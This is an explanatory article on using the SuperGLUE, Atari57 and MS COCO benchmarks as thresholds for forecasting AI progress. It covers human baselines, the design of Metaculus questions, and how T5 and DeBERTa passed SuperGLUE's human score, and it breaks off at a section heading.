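# Benchmark thresholds as milestones for forecasting AI progress: SuperGLUE, Atari57 and MS COCO

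## What benchmarks, records and human baselines are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be questions about a paragraph of text, video games, or photographs in which a program has to find every car and dog. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, researchers can compare scores from different years, which makes benchmarks attractive to people who try to forecast how fast AI will improve. It is easier to settle when a system will score 90 on a particular English test than when machines will understand English, because anyone can look up the test scores.

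Three benchmarks that drew such questions in the early 2020s were SuperGLUE, a test of English; Atari57, a set of video games; and MS COCO, a collection of photographs.

### From a question to a score

One of SuperGLUE's tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) give a typical example in *SuperGLUE*. The paragraph describes Barq's, an American root beer that the Coca-Cola Company bottles. The question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product, and the answer is no. The paragraph never mentions Pepsi, so a system has to know already that Pepsi belongs to a rival of Coca-Cola.

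BoolQ has about 16,000 such items in three parts. Systems learn from the training set, which has 9,427 items with answers. The development set has 3,270 items, including the Barq's question, and also comes with answers so that a team can check its system while building it. The remaining 3,245 items form the test set, which is used for scoring. The system should not have seen these items in training, and the organizers withhold the answers.

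Wang and colleagues first tested versions of BERT, a Google language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large amount of text. They fine-tuned BERT for BoolQ, which means they trained it further on examples of that task. They joined each paragraph and its question into a single input, added a small component that turns BERT's internal representation into a yes or a no, and trained the whole model on the training items, going through them at most ten times. The fine-tuned model answered 77.4% of the test items correctly, compared with 62.3% for always giving the more common answer.

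They repeated this for each of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, starting each time from a fresh copy of BERT, so BERT's overall score combines the results of eight separate models. The overall score is a macro-average, an average in which every task counts equally. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no fair criterion for any others. As a result, a question in a small task affects the overall score more than a question in a large one. The task about what a pronoun refers to has only 146 test items, so one of them moves the overall score about 22 times as much as one BoolQ item.

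To get an official score, a team runs its system on the test questions and uploads the answers to a server, which compares them with the hidden key. The result can go on a public leaderboard, a ranked list of systems and their scores. SuperGLUE's rules limit each user to two submissions a day and six a month. Without such a limit, a team could submit many slightly different versions of its system and keep whichever one happened to suit those test questions.

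### Records and thresholds

The record on a benchmark, which researchers usually call the state of the art, is the best score published by a given date. When SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, the best overall score in its paper was 71.5, from a version of BERT with extra training on related data. A record can only rise or stay the same. The system that holds it may be far better than the systems most people use, or worse than one that a company has not published.

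A threshold is a score fixed in advance, and forecasters try to predict when a model will first reach it. The date when the record reaches that score settles the question. Metaculus, a forecasting website that pools its users' predictions, ran an early example, *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score*, which set the threshold at 90% on SuperGLUE. The pooled forecast gave this an 85% chance, but no model reached 90% in time.

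A rising record is evidence of growing ability only while the score still tracks that ability. Saturation, contamination and gaming can each make it stop doing so. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near its ceiling that they no longer separate systems. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Gaming is raising a score in ways that add little or nothing to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. These problems may not be visible in the score itself, so *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators who rely on benchmarks should require companies to disclose how saturated a test is and whether anyone has checked it for contamination.

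### The three benchmarks

SuperGLUE is a set of eight English language-understanding tasks that researchers at New York University, Facebook, the University of Washington and DeepMind published in 2019. They built it because systems had overtaken the human score on its predecessor, GLUE, little more than a year after GLUE's release. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and existing systems could not, and estimated human performance at 89.8.

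Atari57 consists of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the benchmark as a test of general competence, in which one learning method has to handle dozens of games independently designed to challenge human players. Unlike BoolQ, Atari57 has no separate test set, since researchers score a program on the same games it learned by playing.

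MS COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues gathered them mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). In the object-detection task, a system has to draw a box around each object and name its type, such as dog, chair or person. The 2014 release covers 80 types. The accuracy measure, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100.

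SuperGLUE and Atari57 each have a human score that can serve as a threshold. Lin and colleagues did not set one for COCO, so forecasts about COCO used an AP score alone. A higher AP is better, but a score of 60 has no obvious meaning to anyone outside the field. An AP of 100 can't stand in for human level either. Paid workers made the labels that models are scored against, and Lin and colleagues found that even experts often disagreed about whether an object was present in a picture, so a careful person would probably not score 100.

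### What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people, tested under particular conditions, on the same benchmark. The details of how people produced these scores make it hard to treat them as the level of human ability, even though the phrase "superhuman performance" suggests that they are.

For BoolQ, Wang and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers practised on up to 30 items, checking their answers as they went, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. Five of them then answered each of 100 randomly chosen test items. The majority vote counted as the human answer, and it scored 89.0%. A vote among five screened workers will often be more accurate than the average worker on the panel.

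The human baseline for BoolQ also rests on few items. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that the human sample covers about 3% of the test set, while systems answer all of it. With 100 items and a score near 89%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about six points either way, so a different 100 questions could easily have put the baseline at 85 or 93.

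For four of the eight tasks, the organizers took human scores from earlier papers, which had used other procedures. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the human score of 80% is an average over individual annotators, with no voting. Declerck and colleagues report that the workers hired by the SuperGLUE team earned $23.75 an hour, while those on ReCoRD, a news-reading task, earned $3.60. They suspect that the low wage helps explain why systems beat people on ReCoRD by a wide margin. The 89.8 that forecasters used as the human baseline is an average of scores measured in these different ways. It is a good threshold because it is fixed and public, but the measurements behind it are less precise than its decimal place suggests.

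The human baseline for Atari comes from a professional games tester. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, quotes the test conditions from DeepMind's original paper, which covered 49 of the games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains that, on the usual scale, this tester's score counts as 100% and random play as 0%.

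Two hours is not long to learn a video game. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the human world records for 58 Atari games on the same scale, and the median record was about 4,400%. Record holders had played for hours at a stretch, so the comparison is not quite like for like, but it shows that a program can beat the tester and still score far below the best human players. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, whose program was the first to beat the baseline in all 57 games, accept that the baseline may underestimate what people can do. They treat it as a mark of "reasonable performance", which seems about right.

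Testing conditions alone can change a human baseline. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 153 people on 960 image-question pairs, varying how long the image stayed on the screen and whether people read the question before or after seeing it. Those who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 67% right, where guessing would get 50%. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

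So seven models went from superhuman to subhuman without any change to the models themselves. Readers of a benchmark paper usually can't tell which kind of comparison it makes. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks of this type and found that 52 gave no human baseline, and that only one of the rest stated a time limit for the people it tested.

Several groups have proposed better practices for human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further and proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. That would make baselines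 easier to compare across benchmarks. Forecasters who write "human level" would still have to say whether they mean a representative sample of adults, a screened panel or a world-record holder, because these baselines measure different things.

### What a probabilistic forecast is

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of naming a single one. For a yes-or-no question, one number is enough, such as the 85% above. A forecast of a date or a score covers a range of outcomes, usually summarized by a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below the median and has a 50% chance of falling between the two percentiles.

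Metaculus' *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* asked when a model would reach the human score on SuperGLUE. Its author, Matthew Barnett (2020), opened the question in August 2020 and closed it to new forecasts on 1 November. The pooled forecast of 37 people gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 26 December 2020, a 50% chance by 11 March 2021 (the median) and a 75% chance by 28 June 2021. A model reached the baseline on 30 December 2020, four days after the 25% date.

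The width of a forecast's middle half, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, shows how unsure the forecasters were. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be* (2020) asked for the record six months ahead, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 90.3 to 90.8. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021) asked for the record a year ahead, and the middle half ran from 57.9 to 61.9, about eight times as wide. The SuperGLUE record was 90.4, within its range, and the COCO record was 63.3, above its range.

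A single result outside the range does not make a forecast bad. If forecasts are well calibrated, half of all results should fall outside the range, and the COCO forecasters had left a one-in-eight chance of a score above 65. Judging forecasters' accuracy takes many questions, and it depends on how far the results fell from the median and how much probability the forecasters had assigned to those results.

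## Why forecasters use fixed thresholds and how the questions are written

Benchmarks can supply the many questions needed to judge a forecaster. Researchers publish new scores all year, and anyone who predicts next June's record will know in June how close they came. Someone who predicts when machines will do most human jobs may wait decades for an answer, and people may then disagree about whether it has happened.

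### Why ask about a score

A public score helps most when people disagree about whether a milestone has been met. Grace ran into this problem with Atari. A survey had asked AI researchers when a program would beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In 2020 Agent57 beat the tester's score in all 57 benchmark games, but whether that counted was still a matter of judgment, because there are hundreds of Atari 2600 games and Grace found the phrase about game-specific knowledge somewhat ambiguous. If the survey had asked about the human baseline on Atari57, Agent57 would clearly have met the milestone.

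Forecasters can also address the problem by defining their terms, and Lagerros and Goldhaber built an AI Forecasting Dictionary with Metaculus users to do this. It defines a job as automatable if a machine can outperform a median-skilled employee, with at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. But someone would still have to run that comparison for every job, whereas AI developers already run benchmarks and publish the results.

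AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, from 2025, estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder. It relies on tests by METR, a research group that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person. The forecasters first estimate how long those tasks would have to be for a system to count as a superhuman coder, and then estimate when AI will reach that threshold. Past results are much more useful for estimating the date than for choosing the threshold, so two people who accept every METR result can still predict dates years apart because they chose different thresholds.

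Fast results are attractive too, but forecasters learn little from them if the record barely moves before the question resolves. Metaculus took forecasts of the June 2021 SuperGLUE record until 13 February. By then Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3, as the trade publication Gilbane reported. The pooled forecast was 90.5 and the June record was 90.4, so someone who copied DeBERTa's score would have been equally close. Over a few months, the result can depend on whether one team publishes just before or just after the resolution date.

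Forecasters can also extend the trend in past scores, at least for a while. The best SuperGLUE score rose from 71.5 in spring 2019 to 90.3 in January 2021, a little under a point a month. At that pace it would have passed 100, the highest possible score, before the end of 2021. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which makes long-run trends hard to study. The paper proposes a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. This gives a longer trend, but the combined scores depend on the model and are less simple than a SuperGLUE score, which anyone can look up.

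The most ambitious hope is that forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within months will show whose forecasts to trust on questions about the coming decades. This requires the same people to answer both kinds of question, which was part of the plan for a large tournament on Metaculus.

### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Hypermind, another forecasting site, ran the same questions in parallel. Metaculus had already tried a smaller series in late 2019 and early 2020 with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. The tournament opened in December 2020 to anyone who registered.

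*Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* describes it as a "proof of concept" for probabilistic forecasting about AI. The organizers wanted a large set of forecasts over different periods, which they could use to work out how best to combine many people's predictions. They offered $50,000 in prizes. Of this, $6,500 was for essays on the long-term future of AI and $20,000 for the best forecasters across all three rounds. The rest went to the best forecasters in each round:

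| Round | Open to forecasts | Horizon of the main questions | Questions on the leaderboard | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | 6 months | 29 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | Jan to Mar 2021 | 12 months | 29 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | Feb to Apr 2021 | 24 months | 30 | $7,500 |

The question counts come from Metaculus' *Contests*. To qualify for a round's prize, an entrant had to forecast every question in it, so nobody could win by picking only the easy ones. Metaculus' scoring rules gave entrants the best expected score when they reported what they believed. The rules also rewarded entrants for beating other forecasters and for being right early, since the score was averaged over the time the question was open.

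The questions asked forecasters to predict benchmark records, the number of papers in a field that would appear on the preprint server arXiv, the computing power of the best chips and supercomputers, and how technology companies would do on the stock market. Of the 69 questions with clear results by June 2023, 32 were about benchmarks, 17 about papers, 10 about computing and 10 about the economy. This mix is useful because benchmark records could rise quickly while investment and research activity grew slowly, or the other way round.

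The tournament did not use the three benchmarks as a set, although they were familiar milestones of the same period. It had questions on SuperGLUE and COCO, but its resolved Atari questions covered only the highest score on one game, Montezuma's Revenge, not the 57-game benchmark.

The tournament gives some reason to think that near forecasts are a guide to distant ones, since Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years out were less accurate than those under a year. But the questions people most want answered look much further ahead than two years. They also tend to be of a different kind, such as how AI will affect employment, which can't be predicted mainly by extending a curve the way the next COCO record can. In *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, Metaculus told entrants that the tournament's most distant questions would not count toward their performance for prizes,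 although they might be the most important ones to answer. Forecasters who wanted to win therefore had good reason to spend their time on other questions.

One new method can raise the records on several image benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who didn't anticipate it will be wrong about all of them. Thirty related questions therefore measure a person's skill less reliably than thirty unrelated ones would.

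### The parts of a question

A benchmark question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. These must name the benchmark, the metric, the systems that count, the source of the score and the date. Metaculus included most of these in the title of a 2021 tournament question, which asked for the COCO record in box AP "amongst all models" on 14 February 2023. The pooled forecast was 62.8 and the result was 65.4.

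The word "box" is there because COCO also scores systems on tracing the outline of each object, which gives a different AP. "Amongst all models" means that a system could count even if its developers had trained it on pictures from outside COCO. Other tournament questions for the same date admitted only models without extra training data. That restriction makes the record a better measure of progress in methods, because a company can't set it just by having a huge private collection of pictures, but it may exclude the best systems.

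Restrictions also make scores harder to find. One tournament question used WikiText-103, a test of how well a model predicts text, and its fine print restricted how models could be trained. Forecasters looked at a public leaderboard that included models that broke this rule, so they could not just take the top score as the current record.

The wording of an Atari question must make clear whether a single model has to play every game. A question on the prediction site Manifold, *When will SOTA for Atari 100k pass human median and mean score*, required a single learning algorithm but not a single model. A team could train a separate model for each of the 57 games and change the settings between games, but the algorithm could use only 100,000 samples of play.

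Writers of more recent questions also have to specify whether a system may use tools such as web search. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models predicted future benchmark scores. Their predictions varied much more for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, than for the other benchmarks, especially when the systems taking the exam could use tools.

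The source used to resolve a question matters because sources can disagree. One tournament question asked for the June 2021 record on Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes. The figure used to resolve it differed from the record on the website Papers with Code, and the pooled forecast was below that website's figure the whole time the question was open. A forecaster who relied on the wrong source could lose points despite understanding the technology well.

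When a score comes from a competition, the question's rules also have to cover what the organizers might do. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize*, from another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, was about the winning score in a 2025 contest on abstract puzzles. Under its rules, a disqualified model's score would not count, and the question's closing date would move if the organizers postponed the contest deadline.

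Finally, a question has one date when forecasting closes, another for the record it covers, and a third when someone looks up the score and enters the result. Forecasters had to finish their predictions of the February 2023 COCO record by April 2021 and could not revise them during the next 22 months. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on semantic segmentation on Cityscapes be* (2021) was about the record on 14 January 2022 but resolved on 22 March. Because of such gaps, the rules should specify whether a paper counts if it appeared before the date in the title but reached the leaderboard afterwards.

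### Asking for a date or a score

A forecaster can ask when the record will reach a threshold, or what the record will be on a given date. The two forms are closely related because a record never falls. Write R(D) for the record on date D, and T(x) for the date when the record first reaches the score x. Then T(x) falls on or before D exactly when R(D) is at least x, so

P(T(x) ≤ D) = P(R(D) ≥ x).

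Metaculus used its own method to combine the tournament's predictions of the SuperGLUE record on 14 June 2021. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 90.3 to 90.6, which means a 75% chance of a record of at least 90.3 and a 25% chance of at least 90.6. A forecast of the record on one day therefore contains a probability for every threshold on that day, while a forecast of when the record will reach 90 contains a probability for every day, but only for that threshold.

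A question about the record on a given day can be settled that day by looking it up, and the answer shows how far off the forecast was. A question about when something will happen can stay open for years. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a model will reach 90 by May, always ends on time but loses most of the information, since records of 89.9 and 72 both count as a no. Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to understand, though, and often the closest to what someone making a plan needs to know.

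### Three questions about SuperGLUE

Three Metaculus questions about SuperGLUE look nearly alike but had very different outcomes. The earliest, which opened in August 2019, was whether a single model would score 90% by May 2020. None did, though the pooled forecast from 74 people had given it an 85% chance. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 78% to 92%, so most of the forecasters were confident, not just a few enthusiasts.

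A year later, the next question replaced the round number with the human baseline and asked for a date. A model got there in December 2020, ten weeks before the median forecast. The new threshold of 89.8 was only 0.2 points below the old one. Both Google and Microsoft had systems above it by early January, as VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported. Microsoft's DeBERTa came in two versions, one a single model and the other an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models. With the scores that Gilbane gives, the choice of version and threshold changes the answer:

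| DeBERTa version | Score | At least 89.8? | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 89.9 | Yes | No |
| Ensemble | 90.3 | Yes | Yes |

If only the single model counted, a question with the human baseline as its threshold would resolve yes, and one with a threshold of 90 would resolve no. The two thresholds differ by only 0.2 points. Each item in SuperGLUE's small pronoun task is worth about 0.09 points, so two or three more correct answers there would make up the difference. A change that small is not much progress in AI, but it can determine whether a forecaster was right.

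The earliest question would have resolved no even with the lower threshold, because its deadline passed seven months before any system reached the human baseline. Its forecasters were too optimistic about the date.

The remaining question, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE* (2020), opened eight days after the one about the human baseline. "Few-shot" means that the model sees only a few solved examples of a task with the question instead of being fine-tuned. For BoolQ, that would mean a handful of examples instead of 9,427. The median forecast was 30 June 2023, compared with March 2021 for the human baseline question, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2022 to March 2025. The comparison is imperfect because people could keep revising the few-shot forecast until the end of 2021, more than a year after the other question closed. Still,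 they clearly thought that the added condition made the task much harder.

In November 2025 the question, written by the user isinlor, still had no result, although even the 75% date had passed. A result requires someone to test a model on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning and publish the overall score. Developers had little reason to do this once they had moved on to harder benchmarks, and a model may well have been able to reach the threshold for years without anyone running the test. The question is scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2029.

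Another forecast also can't be checked until the few-shot question has an answer. Metaculus' *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020) asked how many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such a model would need. The median was 107 billion, and the middle half ranged from 25 to 627 billion.

### When the source disappears

Even a question about a popular benchmark can lose the source needed to resolve it. Papers with Code collected results from machine-learning papers into public leaderboards, more than 1,500 of them according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down without notice in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a site that hopes to replace it. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and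 the leaderboards are gone.

Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) directs readers to the last public copy of the old scores, which is on the code-sharing site GitHub but no longer receives updates. That copy is enough to check a record from 2023 but not one set after July 2025, so questions with later dates need another source. Metaculus has such a question about the record on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, on 14 December 2026, for which the pooled forecast was at one point 93.7%. Without an up-to-date leaderboard, someone has to search the papers for the highest score and can easily miss it.

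The shutdown may have delayed the resolution of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which is about a set of competition mathematics problems. The question was due to resolve on 29 August 2025, a month after the shutdown, and was still unresolved in October. The timing suggests a connection, but the delay could have other causes.

Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, wrote in June 2026 that he was reviving Papers with Code, using AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards while he checked the results himself. Forecasters can treat any new leaderboards as a continuation of the old ones only if both use the same rules about which systems count. For example, if the old site listed ensembles and the new one leaves them out, the record could appear to fall.

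Question writers can prepare for such trouble by naming a second source, or people who will decide if no source is available. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced a database of 76 questions with detailed criteria, and a Resolution Council of researchers with technical expertise in AI for questions that are hard to settle otherwise. One question in the database was whether an AI model would score at least 70% on a set of school mathematics problems by 2021. It could be settled by a published score, or by a panel of experts who were 95% sure that a competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried.

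A clause like that could have settled the few-shot SuperGLUE question without anyone running the test. But forecasters would then have to predict what the experts will think, and question writers chose a public score largely to avoid arguments about expert opinion.

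## SuperGLUE: how language models passed the human average

SuperGLUE, the benchmark in those three Metaculus questions, replaced GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that had stopped being useful. In July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human baseline of 87.1. Systems passed SuperGLUE's human baseline within two years, although people still scored higher on most of its tasks.

### Why GLUE lasted little more than a year

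Early systems had plenty of room to improve on GLUE. Wang and colleagues report a score of 63.7 for the best system whose general language training covered only single words. Systems did much better with pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from ordinary text before it sees any of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8, BERT 80.2, and XLNet, which held the record in July 2019, 88.4.

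The human baseline of 87.1 on GLUE came from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which describes it in the subtitle as a conservative estimate. The people tested weren't experts, so a well-prepared person could probably score higher. XLNet's average score was above the human baseline, but it beat the human score on only four of the nine tasks.

GLUE also had a diagnostic set that did not count toward the score. Experts wrote its sentence pairs to test specific features of language, such as double negation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance, people scored 0.80 and the best models 0.42. Models clearly had more to learn about English, but the overall score had too little room left to measure further progress.

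### Choosing eight harder tasks

Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks for the new benchmark and received about 30 suggestions. Each task needed public training data and answers that a program could score, and it could not require specialist knowledge such as medicine. The team also wanted simple formats, so that researchers would work on general methods rather than designs specific to each task.

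Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining candidate tasks on BERT and on paid workers, and dropped those where people had little or no lead. On PAWS, which involves judging whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT got 91.9% right and the workers 84%. People led by 94.9 to 91.0 on GAP, which involves identifying whom a pronoun refers to, but the researchers thought this was too close. They kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE, RTE and a version of WSC.

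| Task | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph |
| CB | Decide whether a speaker or writer is committed to a claim, rejects it or leaves it open |
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer to a question as true or false |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article |
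| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun |

BERT++, the best system in the SuperGLUE paper, scored 18 points lower than people. The gap was this large partly because the benchmark's creators had looked for tasks on which BERT did badly, and it would probably have been smaller on a random sample of language tasks. Several of the tasks also had very little training data (250 examples for CB, 400 for COPA and 554 for WSC), so a better way of learning from few examples could raise the overall score a lot.

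COPA's items are very short. In one, a person's body casts a shadow over the grass, and the system has to choose whether this happened because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. The sentence doesn't mention light, so the system needs to know how shadows form.

MultiRC requires more reading. In one story, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One can't come because she is sick, but on the day all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and there are five suggested answers, including "Yes", "No" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". The system must judge each answer separately, and several can be true.

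MultiRC is scored with two measures, F1 and exact match. F1 is calculated over all the suggested answers together and penalizes both missing a true answer and accepting a false one. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system judged every suggested answer correctly. Exact match is much harsher. On questions with five suggested answers, a system that judges each answer correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 59% of the time. SuperGLUE averages the two measures to get the MultiRC score, and it also averages the two measures used for CB and the two used for ReCoRD.

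### The human baseline

The SuperGLUE team tested people on CB, COPA and WSC in the same way as on BoolQ, except that the workers answered every WSC test item instead of a sample of 100. The workers scored 100% on both COPA and WSC. Because the COPA score is based on only 100 items, their true accuracy on that task could still be about 96%.

The other four scores came from earlier papers. For RTE, Declerck and colleagues recount that workers practised on 20 items and qualified if they got at least 65% right. A vote among five of them then scored 93.6%. For MultiRC, four native speakers voted on a smaller test set than SuperGLUE's. They scored 81.8 on F1 and 51.9 on exact match, and the average of 66.85 is by far the lowest human score of the eight.

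### From 71.5 to 89.3

The record rose quickly at first, then slowed as it approached the human baseline of 89.8.

| System | Developer | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT++ | SuperGLUE team, using Google's BERT | 71.5 | Extra training on related tasks |
| RoBERTa | Facebook | 84.6 | Much more text |
| T5 | Google | 88.9, later 89.3 | Many more parameters, still more text, one format for every task |
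| DeBERTa, single model | Microsoft | 89.9 | Separate vectors for content and position |
| T5+Meena | Google | 90.2 | Not public when the score appeared |
| DeBERTa, ensemble | Microsoft | 90.3 | Several models combined |

RoBERTa kept BERT's basic design but was trained on about ten times as much text, 160 gigabytes according to *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) dates RoBERTa's score of 84.6 to less than three months after BERT's first result. The gain of 13 points, most of the distance to the human baseline, therefore did not require a new kind of model.

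The gain was uneven. WSC rose from 64.3 to 89.0, while WiC rose only from 69.5 to 69.9. BERT had done slightly worse on WSC than a program that always gave the more common answer, and Wang and colleagues thought the small training set was probably the cause. On GLUE's version of the task, other teams had already made rapid progress by generating extra training examples. A large jump on one task can come from fixing a problem like this, and doesn't necessarily mean that a system understands language much better in general.

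*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced Google's T5 in October 2019. To train it, the researchers took a month's worth of pages from a public archive of the web and cleaned them with simple rules. For example, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and threw out any page with a curly bracket because it probably contained computer code. About 750 gigabytes of text remained. In pretraining, the researchers removed passages from this text and trained the model to restore them.

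"Text-to-text" means that T5 takes text as input and writes text as output for every task. It writes even a yes or a no as text, whereas BERT needs an added component to give one. Given the statement "I hate pigeons" and a second statement that the speaker's feelings toward pigeons are full of animosity, T5 should write "entailment", meaning that the second follows from the first. Google could therefore use the same model and training procedure for translation, summaries and every SuperGLUE task, although it fine-tuned a separate copy for each SuperGLUE task to get the best score.

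The format was convenient, but it probably wasn't what raised the record. Raffel and colleagues found that it did about as well as designs made for particular tasks, and they considered size the most important reason for their best results. They trained T5 in five sizes:

| Parameters | SuperGLUE score | Gain over the size below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 12.9 |
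| 770 million | 82.3 | 6.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 4.1 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 2.5 |

Each model is 3.5 to 4 times the size of the previous one, and each increase in size added fewer points than the last. If the pattern had continued, a model with about 40 billion parameters would have narrowly passed the human baseline.

Raffel and colleagues also tested how much factors other than size contributed, using models of about 220 million parameters. Training on roughly 30 times as much text raised the score from 71.4 to 73.9, and their other changes to the design and training raised it to 75.6. These gains are small compared with the 12.7-point gap between the 220-million and 11-billion-parameter models.

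T5's first score was less than a point below the human baseline, but no system reached the baseline for another 14 months. Google later retrained T5 and got 89.3. Its next system, T5+Meena, scored 90.2, but VentureBeat noted in January 2021 that Google had not yet explained the improvement. *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning* (2021) later reported 90.4 for a version of T5 that was also trained on examples written by a language model.

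### How DeBERTa worked

DeBERTa, the first system to pass the human baseline, had 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as the largest T5, so the trend in T5's sizes would have predicted DeBERTa's size poorly.

BERT, T5 and DeBERTa are transformers, a type of neural network that processes each word in a text by calculating how much weight to give every other word. A transformer represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. BERT starts by adding a vector for the word's content and another for its position in the text into a single vector, whereas DeBERTa keeps the two separate.

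He and colleagues give the example of "deep" and "learning", which are much more closely connected when they stand next to each other than when they are in different sentences. To capture this, DeBERTa calculates the attention between word i and word j as a sum of three parts. Write H(i) for the content of word i, and P(i|j) for its position relative to word j. Leaving out the trained matrices that the model first applies to each vector, the attention score is

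A(i, j) = H(i)·H(j) + H(i)·P(j|i) + P(i|j)·H(j).

Each dot multiplies two vectors to get a single number, which is larger when they match well. The first part compares the two words' contents. The second compares the content of word i with the position of word j, and the third does the reverse. Earlier models with relative positions had used only the first two. He and colleagues left out a fourth part, comparing position with position, because it added little. The model then scales the scores and turns them into weights that sum to 1.

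A model sometimes needs a word's absolute position in the sentence as well as its position relative to other words. In pretraining, DeBERTa learns to predict hidden words, such as "store" and "mall" in "a new store opened beside the new mall". Both words follow "new", so their immediate surroundings are similar, but "store" is the subject of the sentence. To tell them apart, the model needs the position of each blank in the sentence. BERT adds this information at the start, while DeBERTa's enhanced mask decoder adds it only at the end, just before the model predicts the hidden words. He and colleagues suspect that adding it earlier makes it harder for a model to learn about relative positions.

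The fine-tuning method, SiFT, makes small changes to the word vectors and trains the model to give nearly the same answer anyway, which should make it less sensitive to unimportant details. Word vectors vary in length, especially in large models, and this can make such training unstable. SiFT therefore puts the vectors on a common scale before changing them.

Pengcheng He and colleagues tested parts of the design by removing them from a smaller DeBERTa. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools, this smaller model got 71.7% right with all its parts, against 66.8% for a RoBERTa they trained in the same way. Removing the mask decoder lowered the score to 70.3%, and removing either position part lowered it to between 69% and 70%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, no single removal lowered the score by more than half a point.

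This is good evidence that the two-vector design helps, but it doesn't show how much the design contributed on SuperGLUE. The DeBERTa that passed the human baseline was also much larger than Microsoft's earlier versions and was trained on twice as much text, and He and colleagues credit the larger size for its result. They did not publish a SuperGLUE score without SiFT. The mask decoder may not matter much. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a later record-setting model that used DeBERTa's separate vectors but left out the decoder, which had been useless in early tests.

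### The task that decided it

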